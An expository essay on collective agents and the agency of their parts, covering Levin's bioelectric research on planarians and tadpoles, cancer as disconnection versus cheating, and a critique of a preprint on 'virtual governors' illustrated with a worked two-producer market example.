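# Collective agents and the agency of their parts

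## Agents made of other agents, and the three questions they raise

A salamander that loses a leg grows another. Cells at the stump multiply, move and specialise until the leg is whole again, and then they stop. A cut near the body requires more regrowth than a cut near the foot, but the resulting leg is the same. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin (2022) takes this as evidence that the cells work together toward a fixed end state, since a process that followed a fixed list of steps would produce a different result from each starting point. No single cell aims at a leg, however; each regulates its own nutrients, acidity and voltage. Levin said in GoodAI's *A Conversation with Michael Levin* (2022) that the network of cells can know what a finger is, although no individual cell does.

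Cells make up bodies, ants make up colonies, and people make up firms, armies and states. The whole often behaves as though it wanted something that none of its parts wants. Several disciplines study aspects of this. Developmental biologists ask how cells settle on one body plan. Evolutionary biologists ask how organisms that once bred on their own came to breed only as parts of something bigger. Social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, ask how many people's preferences become one decision, and philosophers have long argued over whether a group can literally believe or intend anything.

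### Goals, agents and parts

A goal is a state that a system works to reach or restore, changing its means when something gets in the way. This definition follows Levin, who requires plasticity (the system can reach the state from different starting points) and persistence (it reaches the state despite disturbances). For example, the tubes in a newt's kidney normally have walls eight to ten cells around. When experimenters make the cells abnormally large, fewer of them form each tube, and when the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around on itself to form a proper tube by a different molecular mechanism. The cells reach the same end by different means, and the definition doesn't require them to be conscious of either.

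This is a low bar, as Levin and Resnik (2026) accept in *Mind Everywhere*. A household thermostat meets it, unlike a chunk of granite. A marble in a bowl is harder to classify, because it also reaches the same place from any starting point. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* suggests that a goal-directed system, unlike the marble, can go against the immediate pull of its surroundings in the particular direction that leads somewhere better later. A dog does this when it walks away from its food to get around the end of a fence. The difference is one of degree, since a system with more information about the world can take longer detours.

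Levin and Resnik define an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and a goal as something an agent promotes. They escape this circularity by appealing to practice. A goal exists, they say, whenever the tools people have developed for goal-seeking systems, such as control theory and behavioural science, predict well what the system will do. The agent need not achieve the goal. On their account, an embryo that miscarries still had the goal of forming a child, and a political organisation can have the goal of a just society that it will never bring about. Their list of agents includes cells, people, social groups and corporations.

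A group of agents is a collective agent if its behaviour becomes easier to predict when one ascribes goals to the group itself. A part is an agent that belongs to a larger agent, as a heart cell belongs to a body. A cogwheel is only a component of a clock, because it pursues no goals. "Member" is a more natural word for parts that are people or AI systems. Each part has some agency, meaning a capacity to pursue its own goals and to affect what happens to it.

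### A test for collective agents

That last definition borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means relying on knowledge of how it is meant to work. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Intentional Stance* give the example of a clock. Physics might reveal what the hands will show in fifteen minutes, but anyone who knows that the thing is a clock can predict this more easily. Taking the intentional stance means crediting the thing with beliefs and desires and asking what a rational agent with them would do. People who play chess against a computer do this without noticing. They suppose that the machine wants to win and has spotted the threat to its queen, so they expect the queen to move. Dennett's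 *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that people can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

Levin's version adds control to prediction. Suppose someone wants a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Controlling the bird's neurons directly is far beyond current techniques, but people can train it, and the success of the training is evidence that the pigeon is a system that learns. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, argued for treating even cells and tissues as agents.

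For a collective agent, the intentional stance has to be useful for both the whole and its parts. When people cross a large railway station at noon, each is easy to predict by ascribing a goal, such as catching the 12.10 or getting lunch, but ascribing a goal to the crowd is not useful. If half of the people vanished, nobody would set about replacing them. A crowd's status can change in minutes, though. If the same people formed a line and began passing buckets toward a fire in the ticket hall, it would become useful to say that the line was trying to put the fire out, because when somebody dropped out, the neighbours would close the gap.

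Ascribing goals to a corporation usually helps predict what it will do. A steelmaker that loses its coal supplier looks for another, and if the purchasing manager resigns during the search, the successor continues it. A competitor can forecast this without knowing who either manager is. The managers are also predictable from their own goals, such as salary, promotion and getting home on time. But where a founder makes every decision, predicting the firm just means predicting the founder, so ascribing goals to the firm adds nothing, whatever its legal status.

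Animal bodies are the clearest example of agents made of other agents. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, Levin points out, no single cell experiences both touching the lever and receiving the nutrient, so only the rat as a whole can have learned the connection. Its cells also regulate themselves at their own scale, and some single-celled organisms live their whole lives at that scale.

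To pass the test, the stance has to work better than other ways of explaining or predicting behaviour. Saying that a thermos wants to keep the soup hot fails, Levin argues, because no theory about the mind of a thermos explains its behaviour better than basic thermodynamics does, or helps anyone build a better thermos. For a group, the comparison is with a forecast from the members' goals alone. The founder's firm fails because treating it as an agent does not improve on that forecast.

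Levin and Resnik also answer the charge of anthropomorphism. They argue that anyone who looks closely enough at a human being will find only chemistry, so the presence of chemistry can't show that a group of cells has no goals. This seems right, but it only answers one bad objection and doesn't establish that any particular tissue or firm is an agent. Levin and Resnik don't claim that it does, and they want experiments to settle each case.

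Levin openly acknowledges that the test's answer depends on who is predicting. An observer with complete knowledge of every employee, and enough time, might be able to predict what the firm will do without considering its goals. Calling a group a collective agent therefore means that describing it as an agent works best for observers with realistic limits. It implies nothing about whether the group feels anything, a question that Levin and Resnik set aside.

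### Different, indifferent and conflicting goals

Suppose a group passes the test and has a goal that none of its members has. It doesn't follow that the group is working against its members.

A collective goal is *different* when no part represents its content. The salamander's leg is one example. A human example would be a chain of shops in which each clerk reorders an item whenever the shelf runs low. The chain keeps its total stock within a narrow band and restores it after a strike or a rush, although no clerk knows the total, and this makes nobody worse off.

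A collective goal is *conflicting* when its pursuit makes some parts worse off by their own standards. A goal can be conflicting without being different. Soldiers ordered to hold a bridge may all understand the aim perfectly, but some who want above all to get home will not get home. A goal can also be different without being conflicting, as with the clerks, who serve a goal they can't see but are no worse off for it. Someone who wants to show that a group is bad for its members therefore has to show that it harms them, not just that its goal is alien to them.

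*Indifference* means that the whole's goal leaves out the welfare of its parts. In the interview with GoodAI, Levin imagines the body telling one of its skin cells that it would like the cell to stay put as a nice piece of skin, but doesn't care when the time comes for the cell to fall off. Until then, the body feeds and protects the cell. An indifferent whole can treat its parts very well as long as their welfare serves its ends. Similarly, a firm's move to cheaper offices might halve one employee's journey to work and double another's, though neither journey played any role in the decision.

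One test for indifference is how the group would respond if a member's welfare changed but the member's usefulness did not. A firm that keeps paying a worker who will never be fit to return is not indifferent to that worker, unless it does so to keep up the morale of the others, in which case it may be. Indifferent groups are a worry because a change in circumstances can suddenly put them in conflict with their members. If the easiest way for a group to reach its goal comes to harm its members' interests, nothing in the goal itself rules that out.

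Parts can also harm the whole. A cell that stops cooperating and multiplies for its own benefit is a cancer from the body's perspective. Levin suspects that a person who withdrew from a larger social agent would look much the same to that agent.

So far the parts' wants have stayed fixed, but a whole can change what its parts want as well as what options they have. Levin gives an example of changed options: people lock the refrigerator at night and put the key somewhere that their midnight selves will be too lazy to look. The midnight self is as hungry as ever, but getting food takes more effort. Fines and bonuses typically work on employees in the same way. In a tissue, the wants themselves change, because cells share signals so directly that one cell's stress becomes stress for its neighbours, which then act to relieve it. Wants also change when recruits who joined the army for the pay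 find, two years later, that they care about the regiment.

The definition of conflict refers to the parts' own standards, but in cases like these it is unclear whether that means their old standards or their new ones. A developing frog's foot starts as a paddle, and the digits separate because the cells between them die in a programmed way. The foot's goal conflicts about as sharply as a goal can with what a free-living cell works for. But it arguably doesn't conflict with what those cells are disposed to do where they are, since they carry out the programme themselves. The soldier who has come to want to die for the regiment presents the same puzzle, which is much harder to dismiss when the part is a person. A group that reshaped its members thoroughly enough could remove every conflict between its goals and theirs, even if the members as they used to be might have been horrified by the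 result.

### Levin's three questions

Near the end of his 2022 article, Levin turns from cells to societies and asks how people could build larger social agents that let everyone flourish. His discussion contains three questions.

How do the goals of the whole come to diverge from the goals of the parts? Levin says there is no mature science of where the goals of new composite systems come from, whether those systems are human groups, robot swarms, networked devices or AI. He also claims that when people give up their identities to a mass collective, its goals always diverge sharply from theirs, and they become as disposable to it as shed skin cells are to a body. He cites no cases to support the "always". "Diverge" could mean any of the relations above, although the comparison with skin cells suggests he is mainly worried about indifference.

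A binding mechanism is whatever joins parts into a collective agent, such as shared signals, kinship, voting rules or punishment. The mechanisms that evolution used might be wrong for societies. Cells cooperate so well partly because their connections blur the boundary between one cell and the next. Michael Levin warns that people would not necessarily want the same policy for themselves, since natural selection favoured what survived, not what made anyone happy. The ecologist Simon Levin was more hopeful about the same biology. In *Crossing scales, crossing disciplines* (2010), he traced many environmental problems to individuals' unwillingness to take account of the greater good, and wanted to take multicellularity "to yet a higher level".

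Which binding mechanisms would preserve both the gains of cooperation and the members' freedom? Michael Levin wants "optimal binding policies" that serve individual goals and well-being as well as possible, preserving "freedom or empowerment", while the group still benefits from acting as one larger agent. He expects trade-offs between the individual and group benefits. Comparing policies would therefore require a way to measure how much agency a member keeps, and a view about how much of it a given gain to the group is worth.

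## How cells joined in a network come to build what no cell aims at

A living cell keeps several of its own conditions steady. If its interior becomes too acidic, pumps in its outer membrane push acid out until the level is normal. Engineers would call this a control loop, in which the cell measures a quantity, compares it with a setpoint (the value it tends to restore) and acts to reduce the difference. Levin and Resnik think that any significant agent runs such a loop. But none of a cell's own loops concerns legs, so how do cells that each correct their own chemistry also correct, together, the shape of a body?

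Levin's answer relies heavily on gap junctions, which are channels through the membranes of two neighbouring cells that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell's interior to the other's. Cells can also communicate by releasing chemicals that attach to the outside of other cells, and many do both. Levin thinks gap junctions matter so much because they enlarge every step of the control loop, until loops that once kept a cell steady can do the same for an anatomy.

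### From a cell's loop to a tissue's loop

He claims four effects, the simplest of which is wider sensing. Every cell has a resting potential, a voltage across its membrane. When a gap junction connects two cells, current can flow between them, so the voltage of each comes to depend partly on conditions in the other. In a long chain of connected cells, a wound at one end can therefore shift the voltage of cells it never touched.

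A network can also store and process more than a single cell can. In the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, cells near the head have a different resting potential from cells near the tail. No single cell could contain this pattern, because it runs the length of the animal. If the tissue uses the whole pattern as a setpoint, that setpoint also extends along the whole body.

The third effect is that connected cells can't easily keep separate records of what has happened to them, and they respond to a shared record. A hormone that attaches to the outside of a cell has come from elsewhere, and the cell's machinery can treat it differently from the cell's own products. But an ion that arrives through a gap junction is identical to the ions already in the cell, so a trace of something that happened to a neighbour has the same effect as a trace of something that happened to the cell itself.

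Finally, Levin argues that a cell that cheats its neighbour also harms itself. If it upsets the neighbour's chemistry, the disturbance comes back through the channel. Similarly, two people with a joint bank account can't get richer by robbing each other.

This last effect seems weaker than the others. Gap junctions let ions through but not genes, so if a cell acquires a mutation that makes it divide faster, only its own descendants inherit the mutation, however well connected it is. The junctions make the short-term fortunes of neighbouring cells more alike without giving their lineages the same reproductive prospects. Cells can also close their junctions and stop sharing through them.

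When cells connect, what Levin calls their "cognitive light cone" grows. In physics, an event's light cone is the region of space and time it can affect. Levin and Resnik define an agent's cognitive light cone as the region in which a state of affairs can cause the agent stress and prompt it to correct the problem. Stress here means roughly the distance between how things are and the agent's goal. A cell that regulates its own acidity has a cone about as wide as a cell. The cells that regrow a salamander's leg together have a cone as large as a leg, and it extends over the weeks that regrowth takes.

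The cone measures the size of an agent's goals, not how much the agent can sense. Someone may know about a flood abroad, but if none of their goals concern it, the flood is outside their cone. The cone's size is also different from intelligence, which Levin and Resnik, following William James, define as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. A thermostat for a concert hall has a wider cone than one for a bedroom but is no more intelligent. It is unclear how to compare a goal that is a metre wide and lasts an hour with one that is a millimetre wide and lasts a year, so for now the cone is probably best used for rough comparisons between cells, tissues and animals.

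### Worms that keep growing two heads

Levin's best evidence that tissues have large setpoints comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole animal from a fragment. Normally a piece with both ends cut off grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. In *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009) traced this pattern to signals that depend on nerves and gap junctions. When they interfered with the signals, worms grew heads where tails belonged, and did so again the next time they regenerated.

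In 2017 Durant, Morokuma and colleagues studied the effect in more detail in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and, within half an hour, put the trunks into a weak solution of octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. After three days they moved the trunks to spring water, and they inspected them three weeks after the cut. Of 593 trunks, 25% had grown a head at each end and 72% looked normal. The remaining 3% or so had no eyes and no clear front or back.

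Octanol washes out of the worms' tissues within a day. Yet when the researchers cut both heads off two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 of them grew two heads again. They kept doing so through months of repeated cutting, until they were too small to cut. Planarians of this species usually reproduce by splitting in two, and when two-headed worms split, their offspring also had two heads.

Durant and colleagues report that octanol treatment causes no mutations, so genetic damage probably doesn't explain the worms' second head. The second head is also unlikely to be a side effect specific to octanol, because experimenters get the same anatomy when they silence the genes for three innexins, the proteins that make up planarian gap junctions.

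The drug had also changed the worms that looked normal. When the researchers cut 155 of them again in plain water, as much as eight weeks later, 23% grew two heads. Untreated worms cut this way never do. Durant and colleagues call these worms "cryptic" because the change is invisible until someone cuts them. A second dose of octanol made no difference to the odds (24.5% of 439). Two neighbouring pieces from the same worm could turn out differently, so chance seems to decide the outcome separately for each piece.

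The only difference the researchers found between cryptic and ordinary worms was in their voltage patterns, which they observed with a voltage-sensitive dye. The two did not differ in mature head tissue, in the activity of an early head gene and a tail gene, or in the distribution of dividing stem cells. In an ordinary worm, cells at the head end are depolarised compared with those at the tail, meaning their interiors are less negative. Cryptic worms had a second depolarised region near the tail, and every cryptic worm in the comparison that went on to grow two heads had shown it beforehand.

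That is only a correlation, so Durant and colleagues also changed the voltage. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that makes planarian tissue more negative inside. About a third (34%) regrew as ordinary one-headed worms and stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the worms given only the solvent kept two heads. When they gave the drug to cryptic worms, only 1 of 100 grew two heads, compared with about a quarter without the drug.

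This is good evidence that the worms have a setpoint for their anatomy, that voltage forms part of it and that experimenters can rewrite it. It also shows that the setpoint can differ from the worm's current body. The comparison with a thermostat is inexact, because a thermostat starts heating the room as soon as someone turns it up, whereas a cryptic worm keeps its one head until it is injured.

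It is less clear that octanol gives every treated worm a new goal. A cryptic worm that grows one head three times out of four and two heads otherwise doesn't obviously have either result as its goal. Durant and colleagues suggest a model in which a signal running from head to tail constantly suppresses such chance variation in healthy worms, and octanol breaks the signal down. If so, the cryptic worms have mainly become worse at reaching their old goal, rather than acquiring a new one. The two-headed worms are a better example of a new goal, since they never go back to one head without help.

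Researchers also dispute how far voltage controls the outcome. In support of voltage control, Durant and colleagues showed that blocking gap junctions can reverse tail development even after the genes for it have begun to act. They left fragments in water for two days, by which time a tail gene was active at the rear wound, and only then added octanol to block the junctions. By day five the gene's activity had disappeared in three of ten fragments and faded in another three. But the sample was small, and a second head can arise in other ways. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* notes that planarian trunks also grow a head at the rear when experimenters inhibit a protein called beta-catenin, and that an earlier researcher found four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture.

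Nerves seem to matter too. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, a later study from Levin's laboratory, tested whether the direction of the worm's nerve cords helps determine which end becomes the head, using L-shaped cuts that moved the cords out of line. The part of the body a fragment comes from also has an effect. Oviedo and colleagues got two heads from every fragment they took from just in front of the tail, while Durant and colleagues got two heads from a quarter of the fragments they took from the middle of the body. Their dye reached only about a twentieth of a millimetre into the worm, so it could not show what deeper tissues were doing. Durant and colleagues expect voltage to work together with genes and with chemical changes to the packaging of DNA. Voltage looks like one of several controls, and it is very convenient because people can change it briefly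 and then leave the worm alone.

Gap junctions influence the shape of a planarian's head as well as the number of heads. Head shape differs between planarian species, from very rounded to almost triangular. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that after a brief treatment with octanol, genetically normal worms of another planarian species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, grew heads shaped like those of other species.

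### Tadpoles that repair their faces, and some that don't

The planarian experiments are about where a setpoint is stored. A goal also requires that the system can reach the same state from different starting points, which can be studied in the faces of tadpoles. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* (2012), Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disabled a proton pump in embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, which altered the voltage and acidity of the cells. The embryos became tadpoles with a wide range of facial deformities, some of which then corrected themselves. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the misplaced ones would not have reached their normal positions.

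In 2019 Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, deformed the face in four other ways, using three drugs (one of them ethanol) and a molecule that hinders cartilage formation, and measured the tadpoles at several stages. Thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors, initially shifted the angle between the nostrils and the midline more than 10 degrees from normal, but a few stages later the difference was less than 3 degrees. The share of these tadpoles with severely malformed cartilage fell from over 60% to 13%. Among the ethanol-treated tadpoles it fell from 24% to 12%. Among those given the molecule that hinders cartilage formation, the share with any noticeable malformation fell from about 80% to 43%.

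These treatments disturb development in different ways, yet the faces still moved toward the same shape. Pinet and colleagues also mention an unrelated study of healthy tadpoles, which found that facial cartilage becomes more uniform as the tadpoles approach metamorphosis. One would expect this if the tissue corrects small natural errors by the same process.

The repairs were far from complete, though. In one thioridazine-treated tadpole with two misshapen eyes, the shape of one eye improved greatly but the other's did not. The fourth treatment, the drug ICI 118,551, left 90–98% of tadpoles with severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but can't make a missing piece. All of this happens before metamorphosis, so it doesn't establish that badly deformed tadpoles grow into normal frogs.

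Missing pieces can't explain every failure. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared thioridazine with ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. The faces of tadpoles treated with thioridazine mostly recovered, but those of tadpoles treated with ivermectin stayed deformed or got worse, and one cartilage of the lower jaw worsened in every animal. The ivermectin-treated tadpoles' eyes had a normal shape at the first measurement and an abnormal one at the second.

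When one of these tissues fails to recover, that doesn't show it lacks a goal, just as a miscarriage doesn't show that the embryo lacked one. But if recovery shows that the tissue has the goal, and failure to recover shows only that something interfered, then no tadpole could count against the claim that these tissues have goals. Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying the setpoint independently, as Durant and colleagues arguably did in worms, and checking whether the drug has changed it.

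Ivermectin opens chloride channels and so can change a cell's voltage. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how it also makes planarians grow a second head in water with the right amount of chloride. In tadpoles, it may corrupt the pattern that the face would otherwise return to. But the proton-pump treatment that Vandenberg and colleagues used also altered voltage, and some of those faces recovered, so a change in voltage can't be the whole explanation. Jones and colleagues found that the nerves of the two groups developed very differently and suspect that the nervous system has a role. They also found that genes for tissue-dissolving enzymes became slightly more active only in the tadpoles that were repairing themselves, which helps to explain how a face changes shape. No one yet knows how the tissue detects that its shape is wrong, which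 is the comparing step of the control loop.

### Cancer as cheating and as disconnection

Evolutionary biologists and Levin give different explanations of why some cells stop cooperating with the body and become cancerous.

On the evolutionary account, a body is a population of cells descended from one fertilised egg. They begin with nearly identical genes and pick up mutations as they divide. Occasionally a mutation lets a cell divide when it should rest, or survive when it should die. That cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours do, some of them acquire further mutations that help them multiply, and after some years the lineage may become a tumour. This is ordinary natural selection inside a body. The lineage cheats in the sense that it uses the body's oxygen and food without helping to keep the body alive. It almost always dies with the body, but that later death doesn't stop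 natural selection from favouring it in the meantime.

Levin's account of cancer begins with connection instead of mutation. A cell in a healthy tissue belongs to a network with a large light cone. If the cell loses its connection to the network, he argues, its cone shrinks to roughly the size it was in the cell's single-celled ancestors, and the rest of the body becomes merely the cell's surroundings. The cell then feeds, divides and moves to wherever conditions are better, as free-living cells do. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one but has a smaller self.

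The two accounts are largely compatible. A mutation might cause a cell to close its gap junctions, and selection might then favour the disconnected lineage because the signals that would have restrained it no longer arrive. They differ on what is necessary for a cancer to start and what would help treat it. If Levin is right, disconnection could be enough to start a cancer without any mutation, and restoring the connection could make a cell behave normally despite its mutations. Someone who thinks of cancer purely as a contest between lineages has no particular reason to expect either outcome.

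Some evidence supports Levin's account, and some supports the account based on selection. Healthy tissue contains many cells with cancer-linked mutations that never form tumours, so a cell's surroundings must matter as well as its genes. Durant and colleagues also cite a long series of studies in which electrical changes came before visible events in embryos, in regeneration and in cancer. That order doesn't show that the electrical change causes the tumour, since a mutation could cause each separately. In favour of selection, a tumour that shrinks under treatment often returns resistant to the same drug, because the few cells that happened to resist it have multiplied. Levin's account can explain this only by including selection.

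The planarian results also count a little against the simplest version of Levin's account. Octanol partly disconnected the worms' cells for three days while the worms were growing fast. If disconnection by itself made each cell a separate self, growth should have been disorderly. Instead, about 97% of the worms grew into well-formed animals with one head or two, and Durant and colleagues report no disturbance in how the worms maintained their stem cells. Levin could reasonably reply that octanol only breaks the network into smaller patches of cells that share a voltage, so each cell remains connected to others. But this implies that connection comes in degrees, and that moderate disconnection changes what a tissue builds without making its cells act independently. Levin would then need to specify how much disconnection produces a cancer.

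People who compare societies to bodies will draw different policies from the comparison depending on how they explain cancer. Those who think of it as cheating will look for ways to detect and stop the cheats, while those who think of it as disconnection will first ask what cut the cell off. If tumours usually involve both, the comparison supports neither policy on its own.

### Whether cells have goals or only feedback

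A biologist could accept all of these experiments and still object to the word "goal". Feedback explains why a cell's acidity stays steady, and a voltage pattern with two stable states explains why some worms keep growing two heads. A light switch also has two stable states, and nobody thinks it has a goal. On this view, talk about what a tissue is trying to do is a metaphor, perhaps a harmless one, and ions and genes fully explain what the tissue does.

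The objection is partly about words. If a goal is just a state that a system restores by varying its means, then some feedback systems have goals, and the biologist is objecting to a richer sense of the word, which Levin and Resnik don't claim for cells. They distinguish goals from purposes, which require an agent that can think about having goals.

The rest of their reply is about usefulness and includes an analogy with computers. They say that insisting on explaining a tissue's problem-solving entirely through the electrical connections between its cells would be like denying that algorithms exist and trying to understand a computer using only the physics of its currents. This seems right, but a programmer can describe an algorithm without crediting the computer with beliefs or desires. The analogy supports talking about stored patterns, comparisons and errors, a vocabulary somewhere between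 chemistry and psychology, but it doesn't yet support using psychological terms for tissues.

Levin and Resnik also argue from efficiency. Researchers have used a 24-hour treatment to trigger a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate, without directing any of the steps. Levin and Resnik take such a large result from so small an input as a sign that the experimenter has found the right level at which to deal with the system. The result certainly shows that the system is highly organised, but pressing a lift button also produces a large, orderly result from a tiny input, and nobody needs to ascribe goals to the lift. Recovery from disturbances that the system has not met before would distinguish a goal, and the tadpoles are better evidence of such recovery than the leg.

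Their third argument is that goal language leads to discoveries. Levin and Resnik accept that molecular biologists can always explain a tissue's remarkable ability once someone has found it, but they say that finding these abilities took hypotheses borrowed from the study of behaviour. This may well be true of how Levin's laboratory works, but it is harder to show that nobody could have found them another way. Durant and colleagues begin their discussion with a passage from T. H. Morgan, a pioneer of genetics, who wondered long ago whether the difference between an animal's two ends might be electrical and suggested testing this with animals that regrow the wrong end. Morgan proposed something very close to their experiment without mentioning goals.

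Most of the findings don't depend on this dispute. Briefly blocking gap junctions changes what planarians regrow for the rest of their lives, researchers can detect the change in the voltage pattern before it is visible, and altering the voltage can undo it. Some but not all deformed tadpoles recover. Levin says that researchers can explore his hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting his broader claims about minds. The light cone and the idea that a cancer cell has a smaller self depend more on the vocabulary, since it is hard to explain either without talking about goals.

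A better test of the vocabulary is whether it helps people predict things they would otherwise get wrong. The tadpole evidence is mildly discouraging so far. Jones and colleagues say that, under the earlier model of facial repair, tadpoles could respond to any defect short of a missing structure. This is roughly what one would expect of a tissue with the goal of a normal face, but the results with ivermectin showed that it was wrong.

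## How shared signals steer parts that do not know the goal

A planarian worm's body stores the pattern that determines how many heads the worm grows. Many groups behave as though they had a goal but don't store it in any such physical place. For example, a city's bakeries produce roughly as much bread each day as people will buy, although no baker knows the total and no office sets it.

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, a preprint posted in July 2026 without peer review, offers one explanation for both cases. The paper defines a virtual governor as an objective of the whole system that exists only in the signals and relationships coordinating the parts. The parts behave as if they were carrying out the governor's plan, but none of them has to know the plan, understand it or care about it.

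### From a shortage to a signal

The preprint takes the name from electrical grids, an example it credits to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A grid has to generate as much power as its users draw, moment by moment. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the current falls. When generation exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Each generator produces more when the frequency is low and less when it is high, without knowing the total demand or what the other generators are doing. Because they all respond to the same signal, their separate adjustments restore the balance.

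Prices work in a similar way. The system's constraint is that supply should match demand. A bad harvest violates it, and the price of flour rises, which puts pressure on people who have never heard of the harvest. Millers with flour in store gain by selling more of it, households save by buying less, and the shortage shrinks as each of them deals with a private problem. The price also greatly reduces how much each person needs to know. Millions of people's activities may affect the price of a loaf, but a shopper only has to decide how much bread to buy at that price.

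The preprint describes a simulation by Shreesha and Levin in which cells on a grid had to arrange themselves into a target picture. Misplaced cells got stuck because the cells around them were already in the right places and did not move. When a stressed cell could pass some of its stress to its neighbours, they moved aside, and the stress of the whole group fell. This required no altruism, because for connected cells a neighbour's stress is also their own. A shopper, by contrast, may know that the shortage is someone else's but still buys less because bread costs more.

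The preprint also counts much stranger things as virtual governors, including the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere. Anyone who wants to control the sphere's motion has to account for this point, even though there is no matter there, so the example shows how something abstract can be useful for control. But the sphere's atoms don't respond to a signal that some constraint has been violated. The sphere therefore has no governor by the preprint's own definition, and the idea is clearer without this example.

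### Two producers and nine units

Suppose two producers must together supply 9 units of a good. Producing q units costs the first producer q²/2 and the second q². Each sees only the price, and expands until a little more output would cost as much as it sells for. A little more output costs the first producer q per unit, so at a price of p it makes p units. It costs the second producer 2q per unit, so the second makes p/2 units.

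At a price of 4, the two producers make 4 units and 2 units, which is 3 too few, so buyers bid the price up. At a price of 6, they make 6 and 3, and the price stops rising. Production now costs 18 + 9 = 27, and no other way of dividing the 9 units is cheaper (moving one unit in either direction raises the cost to 28.5). An observer could predict this outcome by supposing that the pair wanted to supply 9 units as cheaply as possible, even though neither producer knows the target or the other's costs.

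Now suppose the government taxes the first producer 3 per unit. At any price p it now makes only p − 3 units, so the two producers no longer make enough at a price of 6. The price rises to 8, at which the first producer makes 5 units and the second makes 4. Production costs rise to 28.5 because the pair now behaves as if its objective were to minimise production costs plus 3 for every unit the first producer makes. That total is 43.5 for the new split, compared with 45 for the old one. If each of the first producer's units causes pollution worth 3, the new objective is arguably better. The second producer increased its output by a third, although nobody told it about the pollution.

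*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* acknowledges that people may find it troubling to be aligned to goals that are not their own, but offers the reassurance that they can redirect a governor by changing its signals, for example through taxes, subsidies and markets in emission rights. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes the same technique for computer networks. A central manager that dictates the agents' choices can make a network brittle and hard to enlarge, so designers can put tolls on particular links instead. The paper treats tolls as a special case of a more drastic technique, replacing each agent's goal with one chosen so that the network does best when all the agents meet theirs. Few people will object to giving a router new goals, but giving a person new goals is harder to justify. A toll leaves people's wants alone and changes what their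 options cost.

How reassuring this is depends on who sets the signal. The tax in the example raises what buyers pay from 54 to 72, cuts the first producer's profit from 18 to 12.5, and raises the second's from 9 to 16. Those who lose from such a signal may have had no say in it.

The example also assumes that both producers treat the price as something they can't influence. With only two of them, the first might notice that it can. If it cut its output to 3.6 units, the price would have to climb to 10.8 before the second made the other 5.4, and the first producer's profit would rise from 18 to 32.4. The pair would still supply 9 units, but producing them would cost about 35.6, nearly a third more than necessary. The market reaches the cheapest split only if its members are too small to move the price or don't realise that they can.

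Even when a market works as intended, its objective differs from a body plan because it is built from the producers' own costs. If the first producer's costs doubled to q², the cheapest split would become 4.5 units each, and a price of 9 would achieve it. The total of 9 units comes from the buyers, who are also members of the economy. But nobody could work out how many heads a planarian should have by adding up the preferences of its cells. The setpoint presumably exists because worms that had it survived. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* uses one term for both cases, which hides a difference that matters a lot to the parts. A price responds when production becomes harder for one producer, whereas an anatomical setpoint can stay the same however much harder it becomes for the cells to reach it.

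Markets also leave out some of what people care about. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished people's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which include their views about everybody else's situation. He wrote that the market takes account only of tastes. Someone who enjoys a neighbour's well-kept lawn, for example, cannot register that enjoyment through their own purchases.

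### Coordination without a governor

The preprint claims that governors exist and, much more strongly, that a governor is the only way alignment can occur in decentralised systems whose parts don't represent the goal. It argues that if the parts' behaviour didn't depend on signals about violated constraints, they would do the same thing whatever state the whole was in, so they couldn't systematically correct it.

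One problem is that parts can coordinate by following built-in rules. Levin mentions "mosaic" development, in which hardwired programmes lay out the body. In the textbook version, each early cell makes its own portion of the animal regardless of the others, so if an experimenter removes a cell, its portion is missing. The portions fit together because the rules evolved to work together.

A defender of the preprint could answer that such an embryo can't repair itself and so has no goal. That seems fair, but some systems correct their errors without any signal about the whole, as the shop clerks do when they restock their own shelves after a strike. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) explains why this can work. Each agent in the paper sees only the "pressure" in its own region, roughly how much is wrong there. If each region's pressure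 depends on that region alone, the total is the sum of the regional pressures, so any local improvement reduces it.

When regions affect one another, an agent can reduce the pressure in its own region and still raise the total. Suppose there are n regions, and an action in one can change the pressure in each of the others by at most ε. An agent that reduces its own region's pressure by δ is sure to reduce the total only if δ is greater than (n − 1)ε. With 11 regions and ε = 1, an agent that reduces its region's pressure by 12 lowers the total by at least 2, but one that reduces it by only 4 could raise the total by 6.

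The claim in *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* that reducing local stress "tends to" reduce the system's stress needs some condition like this. Whether it does depends on how the parts affect one another, and a shared signal can't guarantee it. The best-known failure is Braess' paradox in road traffic, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey longer even though every driver picks the fastest route available.

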